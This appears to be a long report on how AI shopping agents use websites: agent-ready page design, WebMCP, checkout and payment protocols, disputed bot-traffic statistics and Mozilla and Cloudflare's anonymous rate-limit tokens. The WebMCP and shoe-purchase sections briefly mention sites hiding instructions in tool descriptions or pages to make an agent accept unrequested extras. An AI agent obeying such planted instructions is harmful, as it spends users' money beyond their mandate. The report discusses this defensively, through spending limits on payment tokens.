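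The growth in llms.txt is also weak evidence of what site owners want. In Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), Ostendorff analysed 584,107 files and found that templates had produced 68% of them. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. The files are mainly meant to point AI systems to useful pages, but nearly a quarter contained no links in the expected format.

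### Labels and structured data help agents more

A site can also make its ordinary pages easier for software to use. It can label each button in the page's code, as many sites already do for blind people's screen readers, and list each product's price and stock in a standard data format.

Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, tested such changes by building an ordinary and an "agent-ready" version of a mock shop, with the same products, prices and checkout. Agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in all. They fully succeeded in 49.3% of runs on the ordinary site and 89.3% on the agent-ready one, and the average number of steps fell from 9.3 to 6.5.

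Most of the gain came from two tasks, extracting product details and comparing products, where success rose from about 20% to over 90%. On the ordinary site, agents often found the right product but reported incomplete information. Success at choosing a product that met several requirements rose less, from 60% to 77%, and that difference could have been due to chance.

The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the agent-ready version included all of them. Besides better labels, it gave agents extra pages of evidence and clearer information about what each product was for. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may handle badly labelled pages better.

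Another approach is to let agents bypass the page. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared four ways of using the same four mock shops, with 91 tasks and four 2025 models. One agent used the ordinary pages and another searched an index of text copied from them. A third called functions that each shop offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The fourth used NLWeb, which lets an agent put questions to a shop in plain language. The first three columns of figures are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1:

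| How the agent used the shops | All tasks | Finding the cheapest product | Cart and checkout | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 291 seconds | $0.52 |
| Index of page text | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 50 seconds | $0.10 |
| MCP functions | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 62 seconds | $0.27 |
| NLWeb questions | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 53 seconds | $0.10 |

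Agents that bypassed the ordinary pages were much faster and cheaper, and better at adding items to a cart and checking out. But MCP and NLWeb barely changed how well agents found the cheapest product, which is often what a user cares about most. Part of the gain may come from better searching, because the three methods that bypassed the ordinary pages could find products by meaning, while the agent that used those pages relied on each shop's search box.

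### WebMCP gives agents functions to call

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, brings such functions into the page itself. A site registers "tools" with the browser, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. A shoe shop could register a tool called `find_shoes`. Instead of opening menus and moving a price slider, the agent would then send something like this:

```
{
  "tool": "find_shoes",
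  "arguments": { "type": "running", "size": 9, "max_price": 120 }
}
```

The page runs the search and returns the matching shoes as data. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* shows a booking page where an agent can choose from three tools instead of having to interpret more than 40 elements.

Shopify turned WebMCP on for most of its shops in August 2026 and told merchants they had nothing to install. According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, agents can search the catalogue, change the cart and, at eligible checkouts, place an order after the shopper confirms it. This all happens in the shopper's open browser tab, so the shopper can watch the cart change.

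OpenAI added support to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app the same month. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it buys anything and lists the tools it used on each website. The list gives users part of the record they need, but it does not show which products the agent passed over.

WebMCP is still experimental. It comes from a W3C community group and is not on the path to becoming a W3C standard. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) describes several changes that year to the commands developers have to use. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is neutral on WebMCP, and the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, oppose it for reasons that include privacy and security.

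Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* found no published figures on how many tasks or purchases agents had completed with these tools, or on how the tools compare with clicking. In principle, WebMCP should protect agents from some dark patterns, such as a barely visible close button. But the site still decides which products a search returns first, and a dishonest site can hide instructions in a tool's description.

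### How the checkout protocols work

Several groups of companies have written rules for the purchase itself:

| Scheme | Main companies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | The messages an agent and a shop exchange to build an order and pay for it |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | How a shop tells agents which services and payment methods it offers |
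| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Signed records of what the user authorised |
| Card schemes for agents | Visa and Mastercard | Card payments by agents, with limits on how an agent may use the card |

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the agent sends the shop a list of items and a delivery address. The shop replies with the price of each item, the tax, the delivery options and the total. Once the user approves, the agent sends a payment token, a code that stands in for the card number. The token works only at that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The shop remains the seller and handles delivery and refunds.

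AP2 deals with proof, and its basic unit is the mandate, a cryptographically signed record. The first version, which Google published in September 2025, has three kinds of mandate. If the agent will shop alone, an Intent Mandate records what the user wants. A Cart Mandate lists the exact items and total, and the shop signs it first so that the user can approve a fixed offer. A Payment Mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

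Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with a token that they can tie to a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds signed requests, like those in Web Bot Auth, so a shop can recognise an agent Visa has approved.

### Buying running shoes for under $120

Suppose a user wants running shoes for under $120 and asks an agent to buy them while the user is at work. Leaving out tax and delivery, a purchase with AP2 could go like this:

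1. The agent writes down how it understands the request: one pair of running shoes, size 9, for a total of less than $120, by Friday. The user checks this and signs it. This Intent Mandate holds the user's instruction.
2. The agent finds a suitable pair at $109 and puts it in the cart.
3. The shop adds a $15 warranty and sends back a signed cart with a total of $124.
4. The agent's software compares the total with the mandate and refuses the cart. Nobody has paid anything yet.
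5. The agent asks for the shoes alone. The shop signs a new cart for $109, and the agent pays.

On a Shopify site, the agent could do the fifth step by sending a cart that lists only the shoes, because Shopify's tool removes any item the agent leaves out.

If the agent skipped the check in step 4, the company that holds the user's card details could make the same comparison before releasing the payment. A payment token with a $120 maximum would also stop the purchase, because the payment company would decline a $124 charge. Either check is safer than relying on the agent alone, since a hidden instruction on the shop's page might cause the agent to accept the warranty but would not change the token's limit.

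If the mandate is only for "running shoes under $120", the shop can argue that the shoes cost $109 and the warranty was a separate purchase. A smaller extra, such as a $10 warranty, would bring the total to only $119, so the purchase would go through unless the mandate also ruled out items the user hadn't asked for.

If the $124 charge went through anyway, the user could point to the limit in the Intent Mandate and the warranty in the shop's signed cart. The Payment Mandate would show that an agent had made the purchase while the user was away. These records would be strong evidence that the purchase was outside the user's instructions. They wouldn't show whether the shop had preselected the warranty or the agent had chosen it, which may decide whether the shop or the operator should pay. Someone would need the agent's log and a copy of the page to find out.

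A signature can also count against the user. Someone who signs "good running shoes, any reasonable price" has given the shop evidence that they authorised the $124 purchase.

According to Global News, Visa says it will handle disputes over agents' purchases under the same basic rules as any others, and those rules depend partly on what the customer intended. But when Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, they had not settled who would bear the loss if an agent bought the wrong thing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

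### Which schemes people actually use

ACP had the earliest large trial. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT, at first from Etsy sellers. Walmart joined that November with about 200,000 products. Albu (2026), in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, reports that people who could buy inside ChatGPT bought there about a third as often as people who clicked through to Walmart's site bought on the site. Those who clicked through may already have been keener to buy. Walmart ended the trial in March 2026.

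The same month, Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that ChatGPT users would complete purchases on the merchant's own site. OpenAI now recommends this arrangement to most developers and offers checkout inside ChatGPT only as a beta for selected marketplaces. The shop therefore regains control of the last page before payment, including any preselected extras.

Visa's plan with OpenAI included spending limits and required customers to approve purchases. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the wallet on November 13, 2026, and that it lets eligible US subscribers link credit cards and approve an agent's purchases with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Mastercard has introduced agent payments on a smaller scale.

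If the user in the shoe example approves the purchase at the end, they have to notice that the total is $124. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that he expects people to approve most purchases at first, but he imagines that after a thousand approvals, an agent will offer to stop asking. A software-enforced limit would matter more then, because nobody would be looking at the total.

Public figures on the volume of purchases made through agents are poor. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify rose fifteenfold, which could still be a small share of all orders. He also cites tests by the software-testing company QAwerk, which found that shops' checkouts, product data and refund systems were not ready for agents. Google launched AP2 with more than 60 partners, but the number of partners doesn't show how many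 purchases use signed mandates.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) reports that the largest share of these purchases went to Amazon, which blocks other companies' agents. This does not show that shops can safely ignore outside agents, because a purchase can be AI-assisted without an agent placing the order.

### Agents that shops run themselves

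Many shops want customers to use an assistant the shop controls. Amazon has Rufus, and Fortune reported that its Alexa assistant could shop only on Amazon. Walmart has Sparky, which it put inside ChatGPT after ending the Instant Checkout trial. Users log in to their Walmart account there and pay through Walmart's system. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, has Cart Assistant.

| Test | Agent the shop runs | Agent the user chose |
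|---|---|---|
| Can the user see what it was shown and did? | The shop has the full record but need not show which products the agent passed over | Depends on the operator, which may not receive full information from the shop |
| Does it stay within instructions? | The shop can build a spending limit into its own checkout | A limit on the payment token can work at many shops |
| Does it serve the user's interest? | The shop gains from larger orders and advertising | It can compare shops, but its operator may have deals with some of them |
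| Who answers for harm? | One company both sold the goods and ran the agent | The shop and the operator can blame each other |

Mistakes are easiest to resolve when the shop runs the agent itself. If Walmart's agent, Sparky, orders forty packs of paper instead of four, the customer knows to complain to Walmart, which has both the conversation and the order. A shop's own agent is also less likely to misread the stock or the price.

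The weakness of a shop's own agent is that it serves the shop, so it has little reason to tell a customer that the same shoes cost $20 less elsewhere. Instacart's Cart Assistant already leads to bigger orders, and the company plans to sell advertising inside the assistant's conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026). The bigger orders may mean that customers find more of what they need, or that the assistant is good at selling.

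An agent the user chose can make that comparison, and the user can switch to another if it does this badly. The choice is less clear when one agent works inside another. Someone who asks ChatGPT for shoes and continues with Sparky may not notice that they have moved from an assistant they picked to one that works for the seller.

### Could people end up with a worse website?

If agents brought in most of a shop's orders, the shop might spend its money on the version of its site that agents use and neglect the pages for people. Bandara and colleagues propose that sites publish a human version and an agent version side by side during a transition, and then publish for agents first. People who couldn't afford a good agent, or didn't trust one, might then have to use poorly maintained pages.

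For now, shops have good reason to serve both people and agents. Walmart sold more through its own site than through ChatGPT's checkout, and shops that hope to sell extras need people to see them. Some changes made for agents also help people directly. Clear button labels help people who use screen readers, and plain-text pages can spare people pop-ups if the site lets everyone open them.

Two versions can also contradict each other by accident. Ostendorff found that the fitness company ProForm's llms.txt listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, while its robots.txt allowed it. If a returns policy had the same mismatch, an agent could tell its user they had 60 days to return the shoes when the page for people listed 30. The user could not easily find the cause without seeing the file the agent had read.

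WebMCP reduces this risk because the agent and the user share one page and one cart. Sites that prefer separate files could generate both versions from the same product data and link to the agent's version from the ordinary page, so people can compare them.

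## What the traffic counts of 2026 measure

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Prince had originally expected this to happen at the end of 2027. IBM's *The web’s top user?* later quoted a figure of 57.6%. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) said only that bots made up more than half.

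Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as "any non-human Internet traffic". That includes search engines, price scrapers, services that check whether a site is working, and attacks. Some reports took all these bots to be agents working for users. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed 57.4% of all web traffic to "agentic bots", and Weiss and colleagues at Cloudflare wrote that "agent traffic" had crossed the threshold.

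### Bots make most page requests but a third of all requests

Prince's figure covers only requests for HTML pages, so it leaves out images and scripts, which people's browsers load but many bots skip. When Cloudflare counts every kind of request, the bot share is 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

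Page requests are the more useful measure for a publisher that wants to know who fetches its articles. Neither measure shows how much time people spend online. Tom's Hardware points out that someone who watches a film or scrolls through a feed generates few page requests.

Prince's claim that the crossover was the first in the internet's history conflicts with Cloudflare's own data. Its review of 2025 attributed about 43% of page requests to people in January of that year and 47% on December 2, so bots were ahead both times (Cloudflare, 2025). The review may have classified bots differently from the chart Prince used, but if so, comparing them wouldn't show when bots first took the lead.

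flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of picking the page figure to promote Cloudflare's charging tools. The blog doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and Prince did say that the data were "a bit messy". But it is right that he presented a count of page requests as a fact about all online traffic.

### Requests, visits and users in a worked example

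A request fetches one file. A visit groups the requests that one visitor makes in a session, and a user is the person who wanted something. Suppose a small camera shop has this traffic in a day:

| Visitor | Visits | Pages per visit | Page requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using a browser | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Chatbots answering questions for five other people | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Training crawler | 1 | 180 | 180 |
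| Search engine crawler | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Service that checks five times an hour whether the site works | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Program trying stolen passwords | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 228 | | 1,000 |

Bots make 60% of the shop's 1,000 page requests, close to Cloudflare's figure. But only 10% of the requests are for the five users who sent a chatbot, and they are fewer than one in twenty of the 105 people interested in the shop's cameras. If each page also has ten images that only people's browsers load, the shop receives 5,000 requests and the bots' share falls to 12%, even though the visitors are the same.

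Traffic counts depend heavily on how many pages a chatbot opens. SiliconANGLE suggests that a person shopping for shoes might look at four or five websites, while a chatbot might search up to 5,000, but it gives no measurements showing that this is typical.

Many requests end without the bot reading a page. In the third quarter of 2026, 37.3% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network received an error code, up from 14.4% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker. A request can receive an error code because, for example, the site refused it or the page did not exist. A bot that retries after a refusal adds another request to the total.

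### What each company counts

Other companies publish very different figures, partly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 57.5% (Cloudflare, June 2026) | Bots' share of page requests on its network |
| 53% (Thales, 2026 report) | Bots' share of traffic to the sites and apps it protects |
| 52% (Cloudflare, June 2026) | Training's share of requests by crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare identifies |
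| 3.7% (Cloudflare, third quarter of 2026) | Share of AI crawling that responds to a user's question |
| 1.7% (HUMAN, December 2025) | Agents' share of AI-driven traffic to its customers' sites |
| One in 31 (TollBit, end of 2025) | AI bots' share of visits to sites that use its service |

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the Thales figure and quotes an analyst who explains that no company can see the whole web. TollBit's figure is about 3%, but it includes crawlers that no user sent.

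The 52% figure is easy to misread because its total excludes people and most other bots. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* gives training crawlers a similar share, 50.6% of "the total", along with 10.7% for search crawlers and 42.6% for people. These add up to more than 100%, so the two crawler figures must be shares of a smaller total, probably AI crawling.

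Cloudflare can also change the figures by relabelling crawlers. In September 2026, it moved some past crawling from search to training, which raised training's share for August from 40.2% to 48.3%. TechnologyChecker notes that the crawlers had not changed what they did.

### Agent traffic grew eightyfold from almost nothing

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. HUMAN says that the 2024 volumes were very low. At that growth rate, a site with two such visits a month would have gone to about 160, which might still be hard to notice among its other visits.

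Even after this growth, agents accounted for only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. HUMAN's chief executive told MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) that about 2% of all the traffic the company observed was agentic. He may have been rounding the report's 1.7%. If so, agents' share of all traffic was much smaller than 2%.

Growth has since slowed. PPC Land reports that agent traffic fell by 4.3% in May 2026. According to HUMAN Security (2026), it then rose by 14.8% in June, fell by 3.8% in July and rose by 27% in August. Traffic therefore grew by about 40% from May to August. At that pace, it would nearly quadruple in a year, which is far less than eightyfold growth.

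In HUMAN's data for 2025, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. An agent can open a checkout page without buying anything, so the checkout figure does not measure purchases. The share of agent traffic that sites blocked rose from about 9% in May 2026 to 21.9% in August, so a growing part of the traffic HUMAN counts is probably failed attempts to do something for a user.

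### How much traffic acts for users?

A rough estimate needs two numbers:

share of page requests made for users = a × u

where a is AI bots' share of page requests and u is the share of AI bots' requests that they make for a user. Both are uncertain.

PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that AI crawlers, excluding Googlebot, averaged 4.2% of web traffic in 2025. The share was probably higher by mid-2026, when TechnologyChecker put AI-related bots at about 34% of bot traffic. If the same proportion applies to the 57.5% of page requests that came from bots, AI-related bots made about 20% of all page requests.

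Cloudflare puts the share of AI traffic that comes from fetches made for users at 3.7%, but HUMAN's data suggest about a third. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when ChatGPT users ask for something, made up 31.8% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN saw in 2025.

| AI bots' share of page requests (a) | Result if u is 3.7% | Result if u is one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 6.7% |

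The highest estimate is more than 40 times the lowest, partly because the companies measure traffic on different websites. HUMAN has around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), and retail, media and travel receive over 95% of the AI-driven traffic it observes. Cloudflare's network covers a much broader range of sites.

Cloudflare's 3.7% also looks too low. TechnologyChecker reports that Anthropic's Claude-User alone made 5.7% of requests by verified bots in September 2026. If AI bots make about a third of those requests, the crawling that Cloudflare attributes to users' questions accounts for just over 1% of all verified bot requests. Claude-User's share is larger than that, so Cloudflare's breakdown by purpose probably leaves it out or labels it differently.

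Visits that these companies recognise as made for users are therefore probably a few per cent of page requests at most. Only the AI companies can calculate the share properly, because they know how many tasks their users start and how many pages each task opens. They could publish both numbers and show each user the page count for their own task. Someone who asked about one camera, for example, might learn that the agent had opened 200 pages.

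### What hidden agents do to the counts

All these figures miss agents that look like people. An agent running in its user's own browser may count as a human visitor, which makes the agent total too low and the human total too high. In the camera shop example, suppose ten of the 100 people using a browser had each sent an agent that opened four pages. The true bot share of page requests would be only slightly higher, at 64% instead of 60%, but the number of users who had sent software would be 15 instead of five.

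Better detection of bots can look like growth in their traffic. Claude-User's share of verified-bot requests rose from below 3.1% in May 2026 to 10.8% in June, probably because Cloudflare had just begun to verify the agent as Anthropic's, according to TechnologyChecker. On September 24, bots' share of all requests rose by about two percentage points, and it rose the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Users in three countries are unlikely to have changed their habits overnight, so this rise probably also came from a change in classification.

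Impostors that use AI bots' names cause the opposite error by inflating the count of AI bot traffic. HUMAN Security found that many requests labeled as ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems. In *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years* (Manic, 2026), Slobodan Manic reports that the largest "AI crawler" in his own traffic was a program that used a nonprofit's name while looking for exposed login details.

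The companies doing the counting also have a stake in the result, because a high bot count helps them find customers. Cloudflare, HUMAN and Thales sell tools for managing bots, and TollBit earns money when bot operators pay for access to sites. This doesn't make their data wrong. Cloudflare publishes enough data for critics to find the all-requests figure that Prince left out, but HUMAN publishes only combined figures from its customers, which are harder for outsiders to check.

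### The forecast of 1,000 machine requests for each human one

On a quarterly earnings call in August 2026, Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, said machine traffic could outnumber human traffic by 1,000 to one within five years, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). He was speaking to investors, and Cloudflare would benefit if they believed him. Still, Prince's earlier forecast of the crossover was too cautious, so the company does not always overestimate the growth of bots.

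Current growth rates are far too low to reach Seifert's figure. Automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1%, according to HUMAN Security. If both kept growing at those rates from Cloudflare's June split, there would be about 3.3 bot requests for each human one after five years. To reach 1,000 in that time, the ratio would have to nearly quadruple every year.

Agent traffic could grow much faster than bot traffic as a whole because it started from so little. But if agents made 1% of page requests in 2026 and human requests stayed level, agent traffic would have to multiply more than eightfold every year for five years, even as more sites blocked agents or charged them for each page.

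Human traffic could become a negligible share of the total even if people still used websites often. TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'* reports the forecast that it will become negligible. But if a person opens five pages to choose a pair of shoes and an agent opens 5,000, agents generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people even when people do half of their shopping themselves.

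## Anonymous tokens that limit use without naming the visitor

Many sites want to stop a single visitor from copying a whole catalogue or trying thousands of stolen passwords. They don't need to know which company sent an agent, which is what a signature identifies. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let a site limit how much each visitor does without learning who the visitor is. Cloudflare announced the project on June 22, 2026, together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

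The partners describe its purpose differently. According to Cloudflare's announcement, browsers could use the tokens "to prove that a human is in the loop". Mozilla, in a technical post by its cryptography engineer Dennis Jackson, argues that sites don't need such proof. It reasons that bots do harm because they can work at a scale no person could match, so a reliable limit on each visitor would be enough. A strict test for humans would shut out an agent that works while its user is asleep, but a limit can apply equally to people and software.

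A usage limit helps only against abuse that depends on scale. It would not satisfy a newspaper that loses ad income whenever an agent reads an article, or Amazon, which objects to outside agents no matter how few pages they open.

### Why the limit needs something scarce

Suppose a site allows each visitor 100 pages a day. If tokens were free and unlimited, a scraper could pose as 10,000 visitors and copy a million pages a day. Each token therefore has to depend on something hard to get in bulk. Mozilla suggests phone numbers, email addresses, paid subscriptions, and accounts on free services that take some work to maintain.

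The strength of the limit depends on what these things cost. If each token required a $5 subscription, 10,000 of them would cost the scraper $50,000. If a free email account were enough and the scraper could buy such accounts for a cent each, it would pay $100. (Both prices are illustrative.)

Mozilla's main example is a VPN, a service that hides its customers' IP addresses by sending their traffic through shared servers. Sites often block these servers because they can't tell an abusive customer from the others. If the VPN company could vouch for each customer anonymously, a site could limit the abuser and admit everyone else.

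### Why earlier systems fell short

Privacy Pass, developed in 2018, let users of the anonymity network Tor avoid solving one Cloudflare CAPTCHA after another. A visitor who solved a CAPTCHA received several tokens to use on later visits. The company that issued the tokens signed them without seeing them, so it could not tell afterwards which visitor had received them.

One version of Privacy Pass does this with RSA, a common type of digital signature. Here is how it works with tiny numbers, where every result is the remainder after division by 33:

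1. The browser picks a random token, 5, and a secret number, 2. It disguises the token by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs the 7 by raising it to the power of its private key, which is also 7. This leaves 28.
3. The browser divides 28 by its secret number to remove the disguise. The result, 14, is a valid signature for the token 5.
4. A website checks the signature with the issuer's public key, 3. Since 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, the signature matches the token.

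The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website has seen only 5 and 14. They can't connect the two pairs even if they compare records, because a different token with a different secret number could also have produced the 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

Apple, Google's Chrome and the search company Kagi all use Privacy Pass in systems where a few parties have agreed in advance who issues tokens. Mozilla explains why it is harder to use on the open web. A site can see who issued a token, so a token from a newspaper's subscriber service would reveal that the visitor subscribes. A list of all the issuers a visitor has tokens from could serve as a fingerprint. Reducing a visitor's allowance is also difficult once the tokens have been issued.

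Apple's Private Access Tokens, released in 2022, build on Privacy Pass and give each user a limited supply. They grew out of work by several companies, including the paper *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021). Apple limits the supply through device attestation, in which the manufacturer uses hardware in the device to prove what software the device is running. Mozilla credits Apple with showing that rate limits are useful to sites, but objects that each token also certifies that the user's device follows Apple's rules about acceptable software. If many sites required such tokens, people would have to buy hardware from a few approved companies to use the web.

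Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would have gone further by telling sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Sites could then have admitted only browsers on an approved list, which Mozilla says would have made it virtually impossible to build a new browser. They could also have used the list to exclude any agent they chose. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

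### How PACT works

PACT lets many kinds of organisations vouch for visitors, and hides from the site which of them did so. It has four main parts:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | An organisation that already has a relationship with the user and vouches for them | A VPN company with a paying subscriber |
| Endorsement | A token with which the Anchor vouches for the user | One of three tokens the VPN company gives the subscriber each month |
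| Moderator | Whoever sets and enforces the limit for a site, often the site itself | A hotel-booking site |
| Credential | A token from the Moderator that holds the visitor's remaining allowance | 400 pages a day on the booking site |

When the subscriber visits the booking site for the first time, the following happens in the background:

1. The site asks the browser for a Credential and lists the Anchors it trusts.
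2. The browser has no Credential for this site, so it spends an Endorsement. It proves that the Endorsement came from one of the listed Anchors without revealing which one.
3. The site checks that nobody has spent this Endorsement there before, and issues a Credential with a starting allowance.
4. The browser presents the Credential. The site asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least one page is left, and learns only the answer.
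5. The site raises or lowers the allowance without seeing the total and returns an updated Credential for next time.

A Credential works only once, so a visitor needs the updated one to continue. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), which describes one way to build such a Credential, notes that a site can therefore cut off a visitor immediately by withholding the updated Credential.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, specify what each party may find out:

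| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| VPN company | That it gave this subscriber Endorsements | Where and when the subscriber spends them |
| Booking site | That one of its trusted Anchors vouched for the visitor, and whether enough allowance is left | The visitor's name, which Anchor it was, the exact allowance, and whether two visits came from the same person |

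These protections cover only the tokens. A site can still recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, an IP address or a browser fingerprint, and a visitor who logs in is no longer anonymous. If a site's operator trusts only one Anchor, the operator also knows which Anchor vouched for every visitor.

Mozilla says people without a suitable Endorsement could still earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in, as they do now.

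### An agent that uses up its user's allowance

An agent can carry its user's Credential. Suppose the subscriber asks an agent to find a quiet hotel in Oslo, and the agent requests 300 pages from the booking site in one minute. With the allowance of 400 pages a day, and an invented penalty for speed, the day might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The browser gets a Credential | 400 |
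| 9:01 | The agent has requested 300 pages | 100 |
| 9:02 | The site deducts 80 more because the requests came so fast | 20 |
| 19:00 | The user looks at 20 hotels by hand | 0 |
| 19:20 | The user opens another hotel, and the site asks for a CAPTCHA | 0 |

In the morning, the site can tell from a cookie that one visitor made all 300 requests. In the evening, it can't tell from the Credential that this is the same visitor, but the visitor's allowance is still low. If the site shares a Moderator with other sites, the visitor has less allowance left on those sites too.

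This arrangement has a clear advantage over trying to detect agents. Schlesinger and colleagues note that a site cannot tell from the Credential whether a person or an agent is presenting it. An agent gets the same allowance whether or not it disguises itself, so its operator gains less by hiding it. A person whose mouse movements look automated can also show that they are within the limit.

But the consequences fall on the user. Schlesinger and colleagues say so, and Mozilla likewise says that the user "remains accountable" for how the agent behaves. The operator that built an agent to open 300 pages loses nothing. The user may not connect a CAPTCHA in the evening with the agent's task that morning, and would find it hard to complain, since the site can't use the Credential to look up the earlier visit.

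Browsers could solve part of this problem. A browser has to track the remaining allowance to prove that enough is left, so it could show the user how much of it each task used. It could also reserve part of the allowance for the user, for example by requiring the agent to ask before opening more than 100 pages.

### When operators vouch for their own agents

Alternatively, an operator could run its own Anchor and give Endorsements to its agents:

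| Question | The agent carries the user's Credential | The operator vouches for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose allowance falls after 300 pages? | The user's | The agent's |
| Can the site tell from the Credential that it is dealing with an agent? | No | Yes, if it keeps operators' Anchors separate from the others |
| Who loses access if the agent keeps misbehaving? | The user | Possibly all the operator's customers, if sites stop trusting its Anchor |

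The second arrangement gives the operator a reason to fix an agent that overuses sites, because the operator could lose access for all its customers at once. It also keeps the agent's mistakes from disrupting the user's own browsing. However, it makes it easier for sites to refuse agents as a group. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may have no operator to vouch for it and would then have to lend it their own credential.

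An operator can also undermine a site's limit by giving each agent too many Endorsements, say 50, to keep its customers happy. The site can drop the Anchor responsible, but only if it can work out which one it is.

Manic (2026) points out in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites never used to have to separate the question of whether a visitor is a person from the question of whether an agent is allowed. A Credential shows that someone vouched for the visitor and that some allowance remains, but it doesn't settle either question. The site still has to decide, for example, whether agents may book rooms.

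### Problems the design has not solved

Hiding the Anchor protects users but makes bad Anchors hard to find. Suppose a site trusts five Anchors that each account for the same number of visits. Abuse makes up 1% of visits from each of four Anchors and 41% from the fifth, which sells Endorsements to anyone. The site sees that 9% of all visits are abusive but can't tell which Anchor to drop. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which several servers would jointly add up. The site would then learn each Anchor's abuse rate but nothing about individual visitors. The architecture draft's chapter on this is a one-sentence "TODO".

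Sites also have to give every new visitor the same starting allowance. If visitors with a VPN subscription got 1,000 pages and those with a free email account got 20, the allowance would reveal which Anchor had vouched for them. A site that accepts both would therefore have to start everyone at the allowance it considers safe for free email accounts. Visitors can earn more through good behaviour, but that doesn't help someone who visits only once. The site could instead accept only paid subscriptions and start everyone at 1,000 pages, but people who can't afford a subscription would still face CAPTCHAs.

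People could also sell their tokens. Schlesinger and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage:

total access = X × E

where X is the number of requests an abuser can make before the site revokes a Credential, and E is the number of Endorsements the abuser holds. A ticket tout who bought 5,000 Endorsements and got 20 pages from each could open 100,000 pages. Anchors can reduce E by rationing Endorsements, but they can't easily stop a customer from selling a few. Locking each Endorsement to the device that received it would make selling harder, but it might also bring back the dependence on hardware makers that PACT is meant to avoid.

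### Who decides which visitors are legitimate

PACT could become compulsory without anyone deciding to require it. At first, a token would only spare its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carried tokens, sites would have reason to be more suspicious of visitors without one and challenge them more often. Eventually, a researcher whose program has no account anywhere, or a person with an unusual browser, might rarely get in.

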